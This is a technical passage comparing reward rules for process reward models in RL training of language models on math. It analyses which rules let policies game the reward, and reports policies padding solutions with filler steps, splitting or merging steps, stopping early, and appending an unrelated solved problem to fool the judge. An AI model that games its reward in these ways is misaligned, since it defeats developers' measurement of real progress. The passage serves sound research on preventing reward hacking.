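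Developers could have a separate program split each finished response every 100 tokens, so that the policy could no longer merge steps by leaving out line breaks. A shorter response would still have fewer pieces and therefore fewer chances of a low score. Dividing every response into ten equal pieces would keep the number of scores constant, but a piece might then start in the middle of an equation, so the PRM would need training on such fragments. Very long responses would also have long pieces, where a single mistake is easier to miss.

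Even ten pieces of an empty reply might all score well, so fixed boundaries would need to go with a completion condition.

### Reading the whole answer before scoring

*Stop Summation* suggests generative PRMs, which write out a judgment, as a possible remedy for empty replies. *CAPO* (2025) uses a language model as a generative PRM to list all the incorrect steps in a finished response in one pass, then penalizes those steps during training. A judge that reads the whole response can detect that nothing follows "Thank you." or that the same argument appears five times.

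The judge's instructions still matter. A judge instructed only to list incorrect steps could find none in a response that stops after a correct opening sentence. To prevent this exploit, developers would have to instruct the judge to check whether the response solves the problem as well as whether each step is right.

A judge that reads the whole response can also change its score for an early step based on what comes later. Training would then need to use the final minimum as a single reward for the whole response. This would make learning noisier, but the judge could lower a plan's score when no solution follows.

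A learned judge can be unreliable even when it sees the whole response. *CAPO* warns that policies can exploit any auxiliary model that assigns credit. Tiwari and colleagues found that optimized 100-token sequences could push PRM scores above 0.9 on flawed reasoning. They also trained policies on PRM scores and attributed about 43% of the reward gain to changes in style. A policy could make such changes even in a complete response with properly separated steps.

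## Other ways to limit what step rewards can pay

Taking the minimum stops a model from earning more reward by adding good steps, but other rules do this too. If they work equally well, PURE's advantage over summing step rewards may have come from limiting the total reward rather than from using the worst step.

### Clipping and the delta rule

Gao, Xu and colleagues trained small language models on math problems with two rewards in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), a paper from the year before PURE. They gave a weight of 5 to a verifiable reward for the final answer and a weight of 1 to the sum of a PRM's step scores, each between 0 and 1.

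The model learned to write long strings of useless steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It ended with steps such as "Step ready", which scored 0.12, and a lone emoji, which scored 0.20. Its return was 146.42, so the response must have had more than 140 steps. The PRM gave these last steps low scores, but any score above zero raises the return when scores are summed. On a scale from −1 to 1, like that of PURE's PRM, 0.12 would become −0.76, and each of those steps would lower the return.

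Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each PRM score $p_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min\{p_k - \eta, \; 0\}$$

Good steps then earn nothing and weak steps earn a penalty, so extra steps can't raise the total. The second remedy, the delta rule, pays the difference between adjacent scores. In a response with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

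Adding up the rewards from step $k$ onward cancels every score except the first:

$$(p_k - p_{k+1}) + (p_{k+1} - p_{k+2}) + \dots + (p_{K-2} - p_{K-1}) + p_{K-1} = p_k$$

Each step except the last therefore has a return equal to its own score, regardless of later steps. The reward for the final answer is added to this return and is the same for every step.

The next table applies these rules to the earlier solution with a serious mistake in its third step. It shows each step's return, excluding the reward for the final answer.

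| Step | Score | Sum | Clip, $\eta = 0.7$ | Delta | PURE's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.95 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.05 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.15 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model adds six filler steps at 0.95, the first step's return rises to 8.65 under the sum and doesn't change under the other three rules.

Clipping and the minimum pass the third step's low score back to the first two steps, which is useful if those steps led to the mistake. The delta rule lowers only the third step's return, so if the first step chose a method that often goes wrong later, the model can learn to avoid it only from the final answer.

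Clipping also penalizes every mistake, whereas the minimum depends only on the worst one. A second step at 0.2 would double the clipped penalty to −1.0 and leave the minimum at 0.2. Clipping therefore trains the model to avoid further mistakes after the first. But it also penalizes every sound step that the PRM underrates, and these penalties can add up in a long solution.

Like the minimum, clipping can favor empty replies. A single remark that scores above the threshold has a clipped total of 0, the highest possible. Under the delta rule, a one-step reply gets no process reward. This rule slightly favors adding another step, because the last step gets 0 but would get its own score if another step followed it.

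Gao and colleagues compared the rules by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five epochs (passes through the training problems). The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Final answers only | 30.6% |
| Final answers plus summed scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| Final answers plus clipping | 30.3% |
| Final answers plus the delta rule | 30.7% |
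| Final answers plus both | 31.4% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but the PRM then added little. Across six models, using both remedies changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding final answers alone. When the researchers sampled tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Known answers don't always keep training on a summed reward stable. In PURE's experiments, a run with summed scores and known answers to every problem was stable, but the summed-reward run here collapsed within an epoch even though it also had every answer. Because all the training problems had known answers, these results don't show whether training with clipping or the delta rule would stay stable with a PRM alone, the setting in which PURE failed.

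### Averages and the number of steps

Averaging the step rewards instead of summing them also limits the total. Gao and colleagues tried this on solutions they had padded by hand, and a solution still scored higher when its last sentence was repeated enough times.

*ScalePRM* tests such rules by training a policy on them. Its PRM writes a judgment of each step and then a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. One reward gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps that the PRM judged correct. If one step out of five is wrong, that share is 80%, but splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises it to 95%.

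The policy learned to do this, solving a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70, so the extra steps did not hurt accuracy in this case. Over three benchmarks, however, this reward did worst of the four the researchers compared.

Another of the four had the opposite effect, leading the policy to put its entire solution into one step. It gave each step a reward of $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps. It then subtracted the average step reward $\mu$ of the whole group of responses and summed the results from each step onward.

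The cause is the same as with PURE's first baseline, which also subtracted a fixed amount once per step. Before scaling, the first step of a fully correct solution has an advantage of

$$K\left(\frac{1}{K} - \mu\right) = 1 - K\mu$$

This is highest for a one-step solution whenever $\mu$ is positive.

A third reward used only the PRM's verdict, 0 or 1, on the whole response. It had no step scores to add or average, yet the policy found an exploit within 50 to 100 training steps. After trying the assigned problem, it appended and solved an unrelated one, and the PRM judged that one instead. In one example, the model answered 2.5 to a question whose answer is 204, then multiplied a matrix correctly and received the full reward. Accuracy fell to nearly zero.

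Limiting the reward to between 0 and 1 wasn't enough here, because the policy could mislead the scorer about the whole response. The researchers fixed this with a format rule that allowed one answer and no text after it. With that rule, training on the verdict gave an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. They did not include PURE in the comparison.

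### Paying for improvement

ExpRL, the method of Xiang and colleagues, pays for changes in a judge's score as a response develops. If $s_t$ is the score after section $t$ and $s_T$ is the final score, the advantages are

$$A_1 = s_1 - s_T, \qquad A_t = s_t - s_{t-1} \quad \text{for } t > 1$$

The step rewards add up to zero for every response. A section that repeats earlier work leaves the score unchanged, so padding a response this way adds no reward.

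The formula treats the first section oddly, though. If the scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the advantages are −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5, so the update makes the first section less likely because the response later improved. Xiang and colleagues chose this form to keep the first advantage on a similar scale to the rest, and two alternatives gave broadly similar results.

The fixed total also didn't keep the steps separate, since the heading marks largely disappeared in the run with a length limit. Xiang and colleagues did not test PURE.

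### Tying step rewards to the outcome

The methods so far limit how much step scores can pay without requiring them to predict the final answer. *Linking Process to Outcome* trains its PRM to do both, an approach the paper calls conditional reward modeling. The PRM estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the solution on a wrong path, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is $\log(1 - h_t)$, and the rewards add up to

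$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1 - h_t) = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t) = \log S_T$$

where $S_T$ is the PRM's estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct. For example, if $h_t$ is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the rewards are about −0.11, −0.11 and −1.61. Their total is −1.82, the logarithm of 0.162.

No reward here can be positive, so neither filler nor later good work can make up for the third step. Unlike the minimum, the total also adds up moderate doubts about several steps. The total is the logarithm of the product of the step scores, but training adjusts that product to match whether the answer was right.

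The paper bases this reward on potential-based shaping, which adds such differences to an existing reward without changing which policy is best. But when the PRM is the only source of reward, there is no existing reward to add them to. The policy then maximizes $\log S_T$, a learned reward that can contain errors like any other.

The formula doesn't remove the incentive to stop early either. Adding a step can never raise the total, so an unfinished solution scores at least as high as any continuation, unless the PRM treats stopping early as a failure. The paper nevertheless reports stable training without known answers.

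This study used PURE as a baseline. The next table shows the paper's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over all six benchmarks and over the three larger ones. The other three have only 30 or 40 problems each.

| Training reward | All six | Three larger |
|---|---|---|
| PURE, PRM only | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| Conditional, PRM only | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| Verifiable only | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| PURE plus verifiable | 46.7 | 54.6 |
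| Conditional plus verifiable | 49.7 | 55.2 |

Conditional rewards beat PURE by 4.5 points on the larger benchmarks when known answers aren't used, but by only 0.6 points when they are. The two methods also use different reward models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from replacing the minimum.

In a separate test of choosing among finished solutions, every PRM had the same training data and base model. With 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the conditional score picked a correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the minimum of ordinary step scores. The shared data and base model make this comparison fairer to the minimum, but the test did not involve training the policy.

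*ScalePRM* links steps to the outcome with a simpler method called selective advantage. If a response has an above-average verdict, only the steps that the PRM judged correct become more likely. If the verdict is below average, only the steps judged incorrect become less likely. Selective advantage scored highest of the four rewards, with 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

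It still encouraged extra steps, and the number of steps kept growing unless a step penalty was added. The paper doesn't define this penalty. The PRM flagged few mistakes in the very long solutions, so the selection had little effect.

*CAPO* uses known answers to put a firmer limit on step rewards. In one setting, each token in a correct solution gets a reward of 2, or 1 if it belongs to a flawed step. A token in a wrong solution always gets less than 1. Step judgments therefore affect only how responses with the same outcome compare. When the researchers made the step penalty too large, the policy wrote longer responses full of easy, correct steps, and accuracy fell.

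### Lowering the process weight during training

Developers can also limit how long the step rewards last. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9B model to edit movie trailers with software tools. An outcome reward scored the finished edit, and a language-model judge scored each turn, meaning one action by the model. The advantage of turn $t$ was

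$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_t^{\text{process}}$$

where the process term compared the turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn. One run kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout its 50 updates. Another kept it there for 20 updates and then lowered it to zero over the next ten.

| Training | Average score | Attempts cut off by a limit | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
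| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model kept inspecting footage and often used up its allowance before submitting an edit.

This happened even though each turn's process score affected only that turn, as under the delta rule, and was never added to the scores of later turns. A careful inspection could get a good score every time, and no turn's process score reflected the downside of using up the allowance. Removing the sum therefore doesn't always remove the incentive to do too much.

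The decayed weight helped most on the longest type of task, which involved sound and transitions, raising scores from 0.201 with outcome rewards alone to 0.293. On the three shorter types, the averages were almost equal, at 0.559 and 0.568.

Zhao and colleagues chose when to lower the weight after seeing the run with a fixed weight go wrong. A developer without outcome scores couldn't have chosen the timing this way, and would have had no reward left once the weight reached zero. The study did not include PURE.

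Xiang and colleagues also used step rewards for a limited time. They trained a model with the judge for 230 training steps, then on verifiable rewards alone for another 500. The model solved 63.4% of problems on AIME 2026, a math competition, compared with 58.8% for a model that had verifiable rewards in both stages.

### The minimum over several reward models

Some developers train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. This is also a minimum, but it guards against a different problem. If $R_j(y)$ is the score that model $j$ gives to response $y$, the reward is

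$$R(y) = \min_j R_j(y)$$

A response now needs a high score from every model. If three models each overrated a certain kind of nonsense with probability 0.1, independently of one another, all three would overrate it with probability 0.001. Models with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the protection is usually weaker than this.

Taking the minimum over models doesn't stop filler steps from raising the reward when each model sums its step scores. Suppose one model gives each filler step 0.95 and another gives it 0.90. A hundred filler steps raise the first model's total by 95 and the second's by 90, so the lower total rises by at least 90. Taking the minimum over time removes this gain, even with a single model.

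Developers can combine the two by taking the lowest score that any model gives to any step. This would still favor a reply that stops after a correct opening step, because even accurate models would give that step a high score.

### How the rules compare

Clipping and conditional rewards also remove the reward for padding, so the minimum isn't needed to stop it. None of these studies trained the same policy with the same PRM under both the minimum and another bounded rule, so they don't measure the benefit of focusing on the worst step.

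The table shows when a policy can gain from each exploit. Compensation means using good steps to offset a bad one, while splitting and merging change the number of steps without changing the work. The entries follow from the formulas, assuming that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy sets its own step boundaries. The last row assumes that the answer to every problem is known.

| Rule | Padding | Compensation | Splitting | Merging | Stopping early |
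|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Pays | Pays | Pays | Costs reward | Costs reward |
| Mean | Pays if fillers beat the average | Pays | Pays if the new parts beat the average | Pays if it hides a weak step | Pays if later steps would be weaker |
| Clip | No gain | No gain | Rarely pays | Pays if it combines weak steps | Pays if later steps would be weak |
| Delta | Slight gain at the end | No gain | Rarely pays | Can hide a weak step, but a single step earns nothing | No gain |
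| Minimum | No gain | No gain | Rarely pays | Pays if it hides the worst step | Pays if a later step would be the worst |
| Outcome-gated | Can't offset a wrong answer | Can't offset a wrong answer | Matters only between equal outcomes | Matters only between equal outcomes | No gain without a correct answer |
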